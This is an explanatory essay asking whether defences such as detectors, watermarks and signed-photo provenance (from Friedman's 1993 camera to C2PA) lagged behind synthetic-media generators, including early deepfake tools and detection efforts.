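# Did defences lag behind generators in the history of synthetic media?

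## Differential technology development and how synthetic media can test it

Synthetic media are images, video, speech or text that AI has produced or altered. Examples include an illustration made from a typed description, a film dubbed into Spanish in the actor's own voice, and a forged recording of a politician. Some official definitions are broader. Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute Releases Its First Synthetic Content Guidance Report* quotes the Biden administration's executive order on AI as covering information "significantly altered or generated by algorithms, including by AI", which would include a lot of ordinary photo editing. Deepfakes are the subset of synthetic media that show a real person doing or saying something they did not. A generator is a model or tool that makes synthetic media, and most uses of generators are harmless.

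Engineers have three main technical defences against harmful uses of synthetic media. NIST, the US standards agency, surveyed all three in a November 2024 report.

A detector classifies an item as synthetic or real from its content alone. It is usually a machine-learning model trained on real and fake examples, and it gives each item a score. It needs no cooperation from whoever made the item, but a detector trained on the output of one generator may miss the output of the next.

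Provenance is a verifiable record of where a media file came from and how it was edited. A camera or editing program signs the file with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone can then check whether the file has changed since. The best-known format is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. A signature is no more trustworthy than the device that holds the key, so the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young et al., 2026) discusses keeping keys in a walled-off part of the device's hardware. A missing record doesn't prove that a file is fake, since most authentic files lack one too.

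A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator puts into its output so that software can recognise it later. It can be very reliable where it is present, but it doesn't help identify output from generators whose makers left it out.

Synthetic media generators and defences have several decades of history, which is long enough to test differential technology development, a more general proposal about the order in which technologies should arrive.

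### The proposal and its sources

Differential technology development means influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before risky ones. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) proposed this approach because bans are unreliable. If a technology has large commercial potential, he argued, it is probably impossible to stop everyone from developing it, and no ban will be completely effective in a world of many independent powers. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal if the banned technology is a machine that can replicate itself in the environment. Policy can still affect how fast each technology is developed and, potentially, in what sequence. Bostrom therefore recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other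 technologies less hazardous.

Bostrom's example was nanotechnology. He wrote that the defence should be in service before many independent powers can get the offensive capability, because a technology that many already share is extremely hard to contain. A test of his idea therefore has to check whether the defence was in use by then, since inventing it in time would not be enough.

Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to answer the objection that steering research is futile because any feasible technology will eventually be developed. The forum summary *Differential technological development* reproduces the passage. Even if that is true, Bostrom replied, it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and funders can change all three. He also noted that scientists who call a funding cut futile because somebody else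 will do the work almost never say the same about a funding increase.

Bostrom (2019) added in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that if the protective technology cannot come first, the gap should at least be as short as possible, so that other countermeasures (or luck) can cover it. The length of a delay is therefore worth measuring, as well as whether there was one. He also noted that the strategy cannot by itself fix a situation in which protection is much harder to build than the thing it protects against, or in which attack keeps the advantage even after both sides have matured. One of the more interesting questions in the history of synthetic media is whether detectors are in that situation.

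Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for research funders and regulators. Their model was low-emission energy, which governments deliberately advanced to limit climate change. They argued that the approach requires being able to anticipate or identify what a technology will do, and to change its timing relative to others. They found that both are sometimes possible, and thought the approach could still be useful late in a harmful technology's spread. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renamed the idea but changed the argument little. The idea is now part of disputes over AI policy. IFP's *Preparing for Launch* calls for defensive technologies, while *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) expresses doubt that defences can be good enough in every domain that matters.

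### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Sandbrink and colleagues classify protective technologies by how they affect the risky technology. Anders Sandberg, a co-author, gives examples in a separate chapter (Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*).

A safety technology modifies a risky technology so that it does less harm. One example is permissive action links, the coded locks that have protected nuclear weapons against misuse since the 1960s. A defensive technology reduces the risk without changing the risky technology itself. Sandberg's example is the seat belt. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as clean energy does when it replaces fossil fuels.

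The borders between these categories are not sharp. A seat belt, for example, is bolted into the car and could fairly be called a modification. But the distinction matters for synthetic media. A watermark is a safety technology because it changes the generator, so it depends on the people who build and run the generator. If a developer releases open weights (model files that anyone can download, run and alter), users can try to remove the watermark. A detector is a defensive technology and does not need the developer's or operator's consent. Provenance is defensive when a camera signs a real photograph, and a safety technology when a generator signs its own output. Substitutes have little relevance here, because a forger has no reason to switch to the nearest candidate, a generator that cannot depict real people.

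### When Sandberg expects the strategy to work

Sandberg's first condition is that somebody can tell whether a technology makes things safer. This is easiest when the technology's effects are mainly direct, and hardest with general-purpose technologies, whose uses are unpredictable and mixed. The defence should also act directly on the problem that the risky technology causes, a condition Sandberg borrows from Sarewitz and Nelson's rules for technological fixes. Sarewitz and Nelson add that people should be able to agree on what success looks like, and that research does best when it improves an existing technical core.

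The defence must also spread easily. A simple, cheap and acceptable device will be available where people need it. Funding must also be able to speed up its development. Solar power is an encouraging precedent. The price of a panel fell by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubled, and decades of deliberate support helped to drive those shipments. Sandberg thinks neglected and unglamorous fields are often the most promising because a little extra effort goes further there.

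Synthetic media scores fairly well on judgement. Whether a camera took a given photograph is a question of fact, so researchers can mark a detector's answers right or wrong. No one can do the same for human enhancement, Sandberg's example of a technology on which people's values divide them. The misuse of synthetic media was also foreseeable. Sandberg cites large language models as a technology whose use in scams and disinformation anyone could predict by extrapolating from earlier systems. One point against synthetic media is that generators are among the most general-purpose technologies.

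Provenance records seem weakest on ease of spread, because a record helps a reader only if the camera wrote it, the editing software kept it and the website displays it. Sandberg makes the hopeful observation that a protective project needs only one willing funder. One funder may be enough to invent a signature scheme, but not to get the world's cameras and websites to use it.

### Four stages, and the lag at each

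Whether the generator or the defence came first has no single answer, because it depends on which stage of each technology is dated. Sandberg's example of nuclear locks shows how far apart these stages can be. After the US government made the locks mandatory, military resentment delayed their use for many years, and crews may have deliberately left the codes set to zeros. A historian could date that defence to the invention of the lock, the order to install it, or the day it would actually have stopped someone, and each date would give quite a different picture of how well protected the weapons were.

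Four stages are enough for synthetic media. The first is invention, when someone publicly demonstrates that a method works. The second is a tool that non-experts can use without writing code or training a model. The third is wide deployment, when the technology is part of products that large numbers of people already have. The fourth is proven performance in the field, which requires evidence from real use that a generator's output serves or fools people outside the laboratory, or that a defence works on the material in circulation, including compressed, cropped or disguised files.

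The lag at a stage is the date the defence reached it minus the date the generator did. A negative lag means the defence came first. A hypothetical example shows how the sign can flip. In this example, year 0 is when the generator was invented and year 15 is the present.

| Stage | Generator | Defence | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | year 0 | year −3 | −3 years |
| Tool for non-experts | year 4 | year 5 | +1 year |
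| Wide deployment | year 6 | year 13 | +7 years |
| Proven performance in the field | year 7 | not yet | more than 8 years |

An enthusiast could truthfully say that the defence was three years early, and a critic that it was seven years late and still does not work.

Bostrom's standard is stricter than even these like-for-like comparisons. Defence-first sequencing means having a working defence in place before the risky capability becomes widely available, so it compares the last row for the defence with an earlier row for the generator. In the invented case, the defence needed to be working by year 6, and nine years later it still isn't. A defence could reach every stage on the same day as its generator and still fail the standard, because proof in the field comes after wide deployment. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) also gives some reason to care about the stage at which the generator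 spreads. In its model, harms become no easier to mitigate, and may become harder, as a technology grows in scale, so the same delay can do more harm later.

The three defences also differ in how early they could appear. A detector that learns from a generator's output cannot exist before that output does, so a positive lag at invention is almost inevitable and is little evidence of how hard anyone worked. A watermark can ship on the same day as the generator that carries it, so its lag can be zero. Provenance systems sign authentic files and need no generator, so they could have come decades early. If they were late at some stage, the cause was not a technical need to wait for generators.

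### How to tell whether a detector works

Proven performance is the hardest stage to date, because a detector can look excellent on one measure and be close to useless in practice.

The most common measure of a detector is the AUC, the chance that it scores a random fake above a random real item. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a detector scores three fakes 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three real photographs 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The top fake outscores all three photographs and the other two fakes outscore two each, so the detector ranks seven of the nine fake-photograph pairs correctly, and its AUC is about 0.78.

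To act on a ranking, though, someone has to pick a cut-off. With the cut-off at 0.5, this detector catches two of the three fakes and wrongly flags one of the three photographs. Its false-alarm rate, the share of real items that it wrongly calls fake, is 33%. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 removes the false alarm but also loses one of the two catches. The AUC is 0.78 in both cases because it averages over every possible cut-off, so it doesn't measure how the detector will perform at the one a newsroom or platform chooses.

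It is also silent about how rare fakes are, and rarity can ruin a good detector. Take 10,000 items of which 1 in 100 is fake, and a detector that catches 90% of fakes with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the 100 fakes. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 real items, which is 495. Of its 585 alarms only 90 are right, or about 15%. In general, if *p* is the share of fakes, *c* the share of them that the detector catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

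share of alarms that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

On a test set that is half fake, the same detector would be right in about 95% of its alarms, because fakes make up a larger share of the material. In the earlier case, where only 15% of alarms are correct, catching every fake instead of 90% of them would raise that figure only to about 17%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise it to about 90%.

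A detector can still be useful if only 15% of the items it flags are fake. It cuts the number of items to check from 10,000 to 585, and a human fact-checker who goes through those will find most of the fakes. But if the detector labelled or removed items automatically, it would wrong a lot of honest people. So "proven in the field" has to mean proven for a particular job, at a realistic share of fakes.

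### What would count as an answer

The claim that defences lagged would be well supported if the lags at wide deployment and at proven performance were positive in most cases and lasted years rather than weeks. The support would be stronger if this held for provenance and watermarks, which had a chance to be early or on time, as well as for detectors. Defences that were widely used and working before the matching generators spread, or within a few months of it, would count against the claim. Defences could also turn out to be early at invention but late at deployment, which would refute the view that nobody thought of them in time and show that the delay arose after invention.

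Because generators keep changing, a fair test compares a detector with the generators in use at the time. A detector that reliably identifies fakes from two years earlier has caught up with a generator that forgers may have abandoned.

Even a clear answer would be limited evidence about differential technology development. Synthetic media is one family of technologies, and its cases are not independent, because image, voice and text generators grew out of overlapping research and their output spreads on the same platforms. There is also no control group to show what would have happened with ten times the money for provenance. And if hardly anyone tried to develop defences first, a long lag does not show that this approach fails.

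Calling generators the offensive side is a simplification. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, objects that informed people often disagree about which technologies are defensive. A missile shield protects a country but may also make it more willing to strike first, and even a vaccine can serve an attacker who withholds it from others. Similarly, a forger with access to a detector can keep revising a fake until it passes. Most uses of generators are also harmless, so holding them back sacrifices benefits in a way that holding back a bioweapon does not. The length of a lag therefore does not measure how much people suffered without a defence. Five years without defences against AI-made advertising pictures may matter less than five weeks without defences against cloned voices on the telephone.

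## Signed photographs, from the 1993 camera design to Content Credentials

In November 1993 Gary Friedman, who led an engineering group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, applied for a patent on a digital camera that digitally signs its photographs. Generative adversarial networks, the first generators to make convincing pictures of people who do not exist, came about two decades later, in 2014. The history of signed photographs therefore gives some idea of how much a head start helps a defence.

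Friedman (1993), in *Digital Camera with Apparatus for Authentication of Images*, worried about people editing pictures on computers, not about generators. He complained that newspapers and magazines already altered most of the pictures they ran. Some changes were harmless, such as removing a distracting background, but some editors put one person's head on another's body. Film had offered a little protection, because an investigator could compare a print with its negative for signs of tampering. A digital camera produces only a file, and an altered file looks no different from an original. Friedman thought that "the seriousness of the problem is not yet widely acknowledged".

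### How Friedman's camera signs a photograph

Friedman also described the design that month in a journal article, *The trustworthy digital camera* (1993). It works in four steps.

1. The camera computes a hash of the image file. A hash is a short number that a fixed, public recipe derives from the whole file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a very different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make another meaningful picture with the same one.
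2. A chip in the camera encrypts the hash with a private key, a secret number that the manufacturer put there. The result is the signature. The camera saves it alongside the picture, which anyone can still open as usual.
3. Someone who later doubts the picture runs free software, which computes the hash again from the file in question.
4. The software decrypts the signature with the camera's public key, a number that matches the private one. This recovers the hash that the camera computed. If the two hashes agree, the file has not changed since the camera signed it.

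An example with very small numbers shows why the public key is safe to give away. In RSA, one of the encryption methods that Friedman cites, the public key could be the pair 3 and 33 and the private key 7. If the photograph's hash is 4, the camera raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The checking software raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash, so the photograph passes. If somebody swaps a head in the photograph and the hash becomes 5, the old signature still yields 4 and the check fails.

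In symbols, with *h* for the hash, *d* for the private key and *e* and *n* for the public key, the camera computes

signature *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*,

and the software accepts the file if *s*^*e* mod *n* equals the file's own hash. A forger who wants to sign the altered picture needs the 7. Working it out from 3 and 33 means splitting 33 into 3 × 11, which takes a moment. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and Friedman expected the supercomputers of his day to need perhaps centuries to split them.

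RSA was fifteen years old by then, and Friedman presented the camera as an application of existing technology. His contribution was mostly sound judgment about how people would attack it. In his paper, he recommended giving every camera its own pair of keys, so that one leaked key would not make the other cameras useless, and suggested that the manufacturer destroy its record of each private key once the camera was finished. The public key would appear on the camera body and could double as the serial number. He expected the first users to be courts and insurance companies.

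A signature shows only that the file is what the camera recorded, so a forger could still doctor a picture, print it and photograph the print. To help expose this, Friedman proposed a coloured border around each image, signed along with it, that gave the time, the light level and the distance at which the lens had focused. A landscape in focus at forty centimetres would look suspicious. In the granted patent, he also had the camera record its distance from several objects in the scene, because everything in a projected picture is about equally far away. He conceded that photographers could still lie with false perspective or a misleading caption.

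Others soon took up the problem. In *An Authenticated Camera*, Schneier, Kelsey and colleagues (1996) designed protocols to prove which camera took a picture, when and where. But the camera had to contact a base station before and after each series of shots. Meanwhile, NASA was offering to license Friedman's invention to any company that wanted to build it.

### Canon and Nikon sell image verification

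Canon seems to have been the first company to sell such a system for professional digital cameras. Adorama, a camera shop, describes Canon's DVK-E1 as the world's first data verification kit for digital SLRs. It was an option for two professional models, one of which Canon put on sale in November 2002. By 2004 Canon had a second kit, the DVK-E2. Tri-State Camera, another retailer, expected it to be popular with law enforcement, insurers and news agencies, and pointed to recent cases of news agencies tampering with images.

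Canon's method differed significantly from Friedman's. Japan's Information-Technology Promotion Agency (2004), in its *Certification Report* on the camera's software, described a keyed hash. The camera computed a code from the image file and a secret key. To check the picture, the buyer plugged a smart card from the kit into a computer. The card generated the same key and repeated the calculation, and if the codes matched, the picture was an original.

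This scheme has no public key. Anyone checking a picture needs the same secret that would let them forge one, so Canon had to lock the secret inside the card and sell the checking equipment. Friedman's plan let anyone check a picture for free. With Canon's kit, an insurance company could verify its own assessors' photographs, but a newspaper reader could not check a front-page picture. The photographer also had to switch the feature on in the camera's settings.

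The agency certified the system on the assumption that attackers would not be experts, because it expected ordinary commercial use and not information of great economic value. One of its examples was construction firms photographing a building's progress. The assumption seems fair for that use, but much less so for a murder trial or a war photograph.

Nikon followed in 2006. According to Imaging Resource's *Nikon D2X, D2Hs, D200* (2006), the company planned to offer image authentication on four of its cameras and sell the checking software separately. *Nikon Image Authentication Software Cracked, Rendered Useless* (Reagan, 2011) gives the software's price as $500 and reproduces a list of intended customers much like Canon's: police, government agencies, insurers, businesses and the press.

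Canon's and Nikon's systems failed within five months of each other. On 30 November 2010 ElcomSoft, a Russian company that sells forensic and password-recovery software, announced that it had extracted the secret keys from Canon cameras. It signed altered pictures with them, and Canon's own security kit accepted the fakes as originals. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Successfully Hack Canon’s Digital Image Security Kit* reported that the flaw affected every Canon camera with the feature, and that the Associated Press used the system. In April 2011 ElcomSoft did the same to Nikon's system and listed nine vulnerable models.

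There is little reason to doubt ElcomSoft's result, although the company had an obvious interest in publicity. In *Information Regarding Original Data Security and Original Data Verification Kits*, Canon concedes that its kits could verify retouched images as authentic. The notice covers three kits, including the first, and refers worried customers to the support centre. According to ElcomSoft, Nikon gave no meaningful reply.

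The mathematics had held up, but the keys had not stayed secret, a risk Friedman had worried about in 1993. In *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked*, Schneier (2011) noted that his own paper from fifteen years earlier had included a way to cope with a compromised key.

### Why an ordinary crop breaks the signature

Even with perfectly safe keys, these cameras would have been of little use to the general public. A hash depends on every bit of the file, so it changes when a picture editor crops a photograph, straightens the horizon or saves a smaller copy, or when a website compresses an upload. The check then fails just as it would if somebody had replaced a person's head. A lawyer can give a court the untouched file, but almost nobody else ever sees it.

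In *PhotoProof*, Naveh and Tromer (2016) reviewed attempts to keep signatures valid after editing by signing features of the picture that survive it. They found that these methods tolerate only a limited set of edits and often provide weak security. They built a working prototype of an alternative, which attaches to each edited copy a short mathematical proof that it came from a signed original through approved edits only, such as cropping and rotation. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the original, so a newspaper could crop out a bystander and prove that it had changed nothing else, without revealing who stood there.

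The industry chose something simpler. Editing software would write down what it had done to the picture, and sign that.

### The second attempt

Adobe announced the Content Authenticity Initiative at its MAX conference in 2019. It aimed to attach attribution and other information to an image permanently, according to PetaPixel's *The First Standard to Assure a Photo's Authenticity Has Been Created* (2022). The BBC and Microsoft led a parallel effort, Project Origin, against disinformation in the news. The two efforts joined in 2021 as C2PA, which published a draft specification that September, according to Adobe's *Announcing the C2PA Draft Specification* (2021). Adobe added Content Credentials to Photoshop in October, and C2PA (2022) released version 1.0 on 26 January 2022.

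The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Milestones in digital content provenance* lists Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft, Truepic and Twitter as the companies that led C2PA at the time. None was a camera maker. Clifford Lynch rightly observed in CNI's *C2PA Industry Specification for Content Provenance* that the fundamental ideas were not new. The new parts were a common format and companies with enough influence to spread it.

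The signed record that accompanies a file is called a manifest. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification divides it into three parts. Assertions are individual statements about the file, such as which device captured it or what edits someone made. The claim combines the assertions with some further information. The claim signature is a digital signature over the claim, of the kind Friedman described.

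When a photographer takes a picture of a flood, for example, the camera writes a manifest containing assertions about the camera, a thumbnail of the picture and a hash that ties the manifest to that image. The camera signs the claim and embeds everything in the JPEG file. When a picture editor at the newspaper crops the photograph, the editing program writes a second manifest with an assertion about the crop and a hash of the cropped version. This manifest also lists the original photograph as an "ingredient", C2PA's word for an earlier file used to make the current one. The program signs the second manifest with its own credential.

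A reader's software starts with the newest manifest. It checks that the signature is valid, that nobody has revoked the signer's credential, and that the hash matches the picture on the screen. Then it validates the ingredient too, and so on down the chain. The crop no longer makes verification fail, because the newest signature covers the cropped picture and the older manifest records where it came from.

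C2PA's drawback is that the reader has to trust more parties. Friedman's check depended only on the camera manufacturer, and PhotoProof would have proved that a cropped photo had only been cropped. With C2PA, the reader relies on the editing program to describe its edits truthfully, and can check that description only roughly, by comparing the image with the thumbnail of the original. A valid signature shows who vouched for a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but the statement can still be false if the signer was dishonest.

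Generators can also sign their output, as OpenAI's video generator does, so the same standard is used both to prove that real photographs are real and to disclose that synthetic media is synthetic. Success at one use is only loosely related to success at the other.

### What a missing credential shows

If every genuine photograph had a credential, a picture without one would be suspect. But people will go on believing pictures without credentials until such pictures become unusual, as Amateur Photographer pointed out in its review of an early camera that could add credentials.

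Suppose 10,000 photographs are circulating as news, and 100 of them are fakes with no credentials. If 2% of the real ones have credentials, another 9,702 real pictures lack them, so a picture without a credential has a 1.02% chance of being fake. That is hardly different from the 1% chance for any picture in the pile. If half of the real pictures have credentials, the chance is still only 2%. It gets to 50% when 99% of the real pictures have them. With *p* again for the share of fakes, and *q* for the share of real pictures that reach the viewer with a credential,

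chance that a picture without a credential is fake = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

If 99% of cameras signed their pictures but websites removed half the credentials, *q* would be about 50%, and a missing credential would again mean almost nothing.

A credential that is present can be useful much sooner. A photographer accused of faking a picture can produce the signed original, whether or not other cameras have the feature. Human rights groups originally wanted the technology for this purpose. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that his organisation, WITNESS, began work on trustworthy capture tools about fifteen years earlier because people kept dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as fake. With the Guardian Project, a group of software developers, WITNESS built an app now called ProofMode and argued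 that every camera should have such a mode. They talked to many of the big technology companies, including Apple in about 2016 or 2017, but Gregory writes that they "were too early".

### Cameras and phones

In 2023, thirty years after Friedman's application, Leica began selling the M11-P, the first full production camera with Content Credentials that Amateur Photographer had seen. Leica's cameras are expensive, and relatively few people buy them. The first C2PA camcorder, Sony's PXW-Z300, followed in 2025.

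Phones matter more, since most people have no other camera. Google's Pixel 10 brought Content Credentials to photographs from an ordinary phone in 2025.

Apple developed its own way of signing photographs. PetaPixel's *Apple Seems to Be Making an iPhone Photo Authentication Feature* (2026) reported in August that a test version of the iPhone's software mentioned a feature called Reference Image, which Apple announced in September with the iPhone 18 Pro. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) explains that the phone signs the data as it comes off the camera sensor. Apple's servers then develop the data into a picture, which carries Apple's signature. This shifts trust from C2PA to Apple. PetaPixel's *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026), published in October, counts Apple among the companies now engaging with content authenticity,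 a field still centred on C2PA.

InfoQ found that developers objected to Apple's design. Some pointed out that a user can photograph a screen, the same problem as Friedman's doctored print thirty-three years earlier. Others disliked that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Reference Image is also a camera mode, so it presumably covers only the pictures the owner chooses to take in that mode. Even so, Apple now sells a phone that does much of what WITNESS had asked for when it approached the company a decade earlier.

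The security of signing cameras is still unsettled. In 2025 a photographer showed that one of Nikon's new C2PA cameras could sign a picture it had not taken, and Nikon suspended its credential service and revoked the certificates it had issued. This was a better response than in 2011, helped by C2PA's provision for revoking credentials. However, revocation also invalidates the proof attached to pictures that honest photographers have already taken.

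### What platforms do with credentials

In 2024 TikTok and LinkedIn said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, and Meta said it would use them for AI images. Journalists have since tested whether the labelling works.

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora app and confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials identifying it as AI-generated. They then posted it to eight large social platforms with the default settings, and all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told users that the video was synthetic, but it put the notice in the description, which viewers see only if they click through, and labelled the video "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI. Google, which owns YouTube and sits on C2PA's steering committee, replied that adoption would take time.

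Eight failures out of eight on the default path are hard to attribute to chance. But one clip isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, and the results might have differed with another format or in another week.

Larger tests had more mixed results. In the autumn of 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts of AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators, and TikTok labelled only content made with its own tool. The companies that responded did not dispute the findings. Andy Parsons of Adobe said, in partial explanation, that many platforms read the C2PA data but sometimes use it internally without showing it to users.

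Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 items. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram, the only platform that had not improved, labelled 15 of 105 images. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, noted that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube had labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. Some of the remaining failures began before the images were uploaded. Meta, another member of C2PA's steering committee, did not seem to be putting credentials on images from its own meta.ai generator, so other platforms had none to read.

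Users can also lose credentials accidentally. The Decoder, an AI news site, found that Sora's download button kept the credentials on a video, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them.

These tests probably overstate how well the system defends against deception. The testers used generators from large companies that had promised to mark their output, and did not try to hide anything. Ibrahim (2026), in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, points out that bad actors can choose models that leave no such signals. He works for Truepic, which sells image authentication and wants customers to rely on signed originals instead, but his point is still valid.

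The tests also covered only one of the standard's two uses, labelling synthetic media, which platforms can also do with watermarks or their own records. Nobody in these audits tested the other use by posting a signed photograph from a camera to see whether viewers could verify it. The closest evidence is the Post's result, which is discouraging because a platform that removes the credentials from an AI video is likely to remove them from a genuine one too.

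### Broadcasters and the war in Ukraine

News broadcasters should find this easier than social platforms, because they control most of the equipment between the lens and the viewer and have a reputation to protect. The Japanese technology writer Kodera (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* ("AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine"), reported on an October 2026 summit in Tokyo where broadcasters compared their progress towards the ideal of "glass to glass", an unbroken signed record from the camera's lens to the viewer's screen.

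Television news reports that reach viewers with their credentials intact are some way off. Sony's camcorder can sign video, but news organisations get footage from many other cameras. Adobe's Premiere editing program supports C2PA, but the specialised programs that newsrooms use to cut reports do not. A station's archive system, video servers and encoders would also have to preserve the record, which would then have to survive transmission to a television set. Still photographs are further along. More and more of them arrive at broadcasters with credentials, and Kodera judges that the system is starting to work for photographs.

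Kodera thinks the purpose of C2PA has reversed since it began. People had expected signatures to help expose fakes, but now that AI video looks real, the pressing task is to sign authentic material. He connects this change to wartime Ukraine, where the public broadcaster has had to respond to AI disinformation and the problem is proving that real footage is real. WITNESS had faced the same problem in Syria before there were any generators.

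### The lag at each stage

Friedman's 1993 camera design was already late as a defence against altered photographs, the threat he had in mind. Adobe had been selling Photoshop since 1990, and by his own account such pictures were everywhere. The design looks very early, though, as a defence against image generators.

| Stage | Image generators | Signed photographs | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 2014 | 1993 | −21 years |
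| Tool for non-experts | 2022 | about 2002 (Canon's kit); 2021 (Photoshop) | −20 years or −1 year |
| Wide deployment | 2023 | 2025 at the earliest | at least +2 years |
| Proven performance in the field | 2023 | not yet | more than 3 years |

The generator dates mark the arrival of generative adversarial networks, the arrival of the first popular tools that turned a typed description into a realistic picture, and the year such tools spread to search engines and ordinary editing software. An AI picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket also fooled many people in March 2023, which is some evidence of field performance. The 2025 date for signed photographs is generous because it counts the Pixel 10 as wide deployment, although most phones could not sign pictures that year and the platforms in the Post's test were discarding credentials.

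The second row has two dates because Canon's kit, which was on the market about twenty years before the matching generators, failed in between, and from November 2010 nobody could rely on it. The lead was therefore lost before the first generators arrived, except for specialist apps such as ProofMode.

The 21-year lead in the first row also needs qualifying, because Friedman's signature works only for untouched files. That suits a courtroom, but photographs that strangers crop, compress and repost need a signature that survives editing. PhotoProof's prototype for this dates from 2016 and C2PA's specification from 2022, so the defence was two to eight years behind the generators even when it was invented.

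## Face-swap video and the first detectors, 2014 to 2020

The US government was already funding detectors when the first videos known as deepfakes appeared on Reddit in late 2017. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had begun a programme to detect manipulated images and video in 2016.

### From Face2Face to FakeApp

Computer-graphics researchers had been altering faces in video for twenty years by then. *FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019) traces the work back to Video Rewrite, a 1997 program that gave a filmed person new mouth movements, and to one of the first automatic face swaps in 2011. *Face2Face* (Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues, 2020), a 2016 conference paper later put online, describes a system that changes facial expressions in video live. An actor pulls faces at an ordinary webcam, and the person in a YouTube clip makes the same expressions.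 The software fits a three-dimensional model to both faces, transfers the actor's expression and redraws the other face to match the clip's lighting. It fills in the inside of the mouth using a matching frame of the person in the clip, so the teeth are that person's own. The researchers had dubbing and translated video calls in mind.

Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) report in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* that most of the deepfakes people posted were made with autoencoders, which are simpler than generative adversarial networks (GANs). They tried both and found that the GANs of the time worked poorly in dim light. One of them left the eyes pointing in different directions. Journalists often credit deepfakes to GANs, but because most deepfakes were made without them, 2014, the year GANs were introduced, is a poor starting date for face swaps.

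A Reddit user called "deepfakes", who put celebrities' faces into existing videos, first posted in November 2017, according to Recorded Future (2021). By mid-January 2018 other Reddit users had built FakeApp, a desktop program that ran the method for people who could not code, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*. The Next Web (2018) reported that users only had to install FakeApp and feed it material, and that its developer hoped to reduce the job to pressing one button. In February, Reddit and Pornhub banned the videos, many of which were pornographic. That month *How to identify if an online video is fake* (Tait, 2018) advised readers to learn to spot fakes themselves, which was about the only defence most people had.

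DeepFaceLab followed later that year as free, open-source software. In *DeepFaceLab*, its developers Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020) called it the dominant face-swapping framework. It needed two videos and a graphics card with 2 gigabytes of memory. Its users' videos had drawn more than 100 million views. The developers also argued that it helped defenders, because detectors need good fakes to learn from. Facebook's use of DeepFaceLab's output in a training set for detectors supports that argument, but detector researchers could have obtained those fakes without a public release of the software.

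### One encoder and two decoders

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers called the code, and the decoder approximately redraws the picture from the code. A face swap uses one encoder and two decoders. To put a celebrity's face on an actor in an existing video, the software takes four steps.

1. It finds the face in each frame of both people's footage, crops it and rotates it to a standard position.
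2. It trains the encoder on both people's faces, one decoder on the actor's face only, and the other decoder on the celebrity's face only. Training rewards each decoder for redrawing its own person accurately.
3. It encodes the actor's face from a frame of the video, but gives the code to the celebrity's decoder.
4. It blends the new face into the frame, and goes on to the next one.

The third step works because the two people share an encoder. Both decoders work from its codes, so the codes come to capture what varies in the same way for both faces, such as pose, expression and lighting. Each decoder adds what is particular to one person. Suppose the code for a frame of the actor amounts to "head turned left, mouth half open, light from above" (real codes are not readable like this). The celebrity's decoder then draws the celebrity's face with the same pose, expression and lighting. If each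 person had a separate encoder, the celebrity's decoder could not produce a matching face from the actor's codes.

In symbols, let *x* be a picture of the actor, *y* a picture of the celebrity, *E* the encoder, and *A* and *B* the actor's and the celebrity's decoders. Training adjusts all three networks until

*A*(*E*(*x*)) ≈ *x* and *B*(*E*(*y*)) ≈ *y*,

and the swapped face is *B*(*E*(*x*)). Nobody needs footage of the two people making the same expression. Each new pair of people does need a new training run, which took about a day on one graphics processor by Dolhansky and colleagues' estimate. That is expensive for someone who wants fakes of thousands of people, but hardly an obstacle for someone who wants to fake one politician.

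### MediFor's three kinds of inconsistency

Image forensics was an established field long before deepfakes. Rössler and colleagues cite 2007 work on tampered video and a 2014 paper on using physiological signs to recognise computer-generated faces in video. However, the tools were mostly for experts examining one item at a time. DARPA judged that the field "currently favors the manipulator", and its Media Forensics programme (MediFor) set out to build a single platform that would check images and videos automatically.

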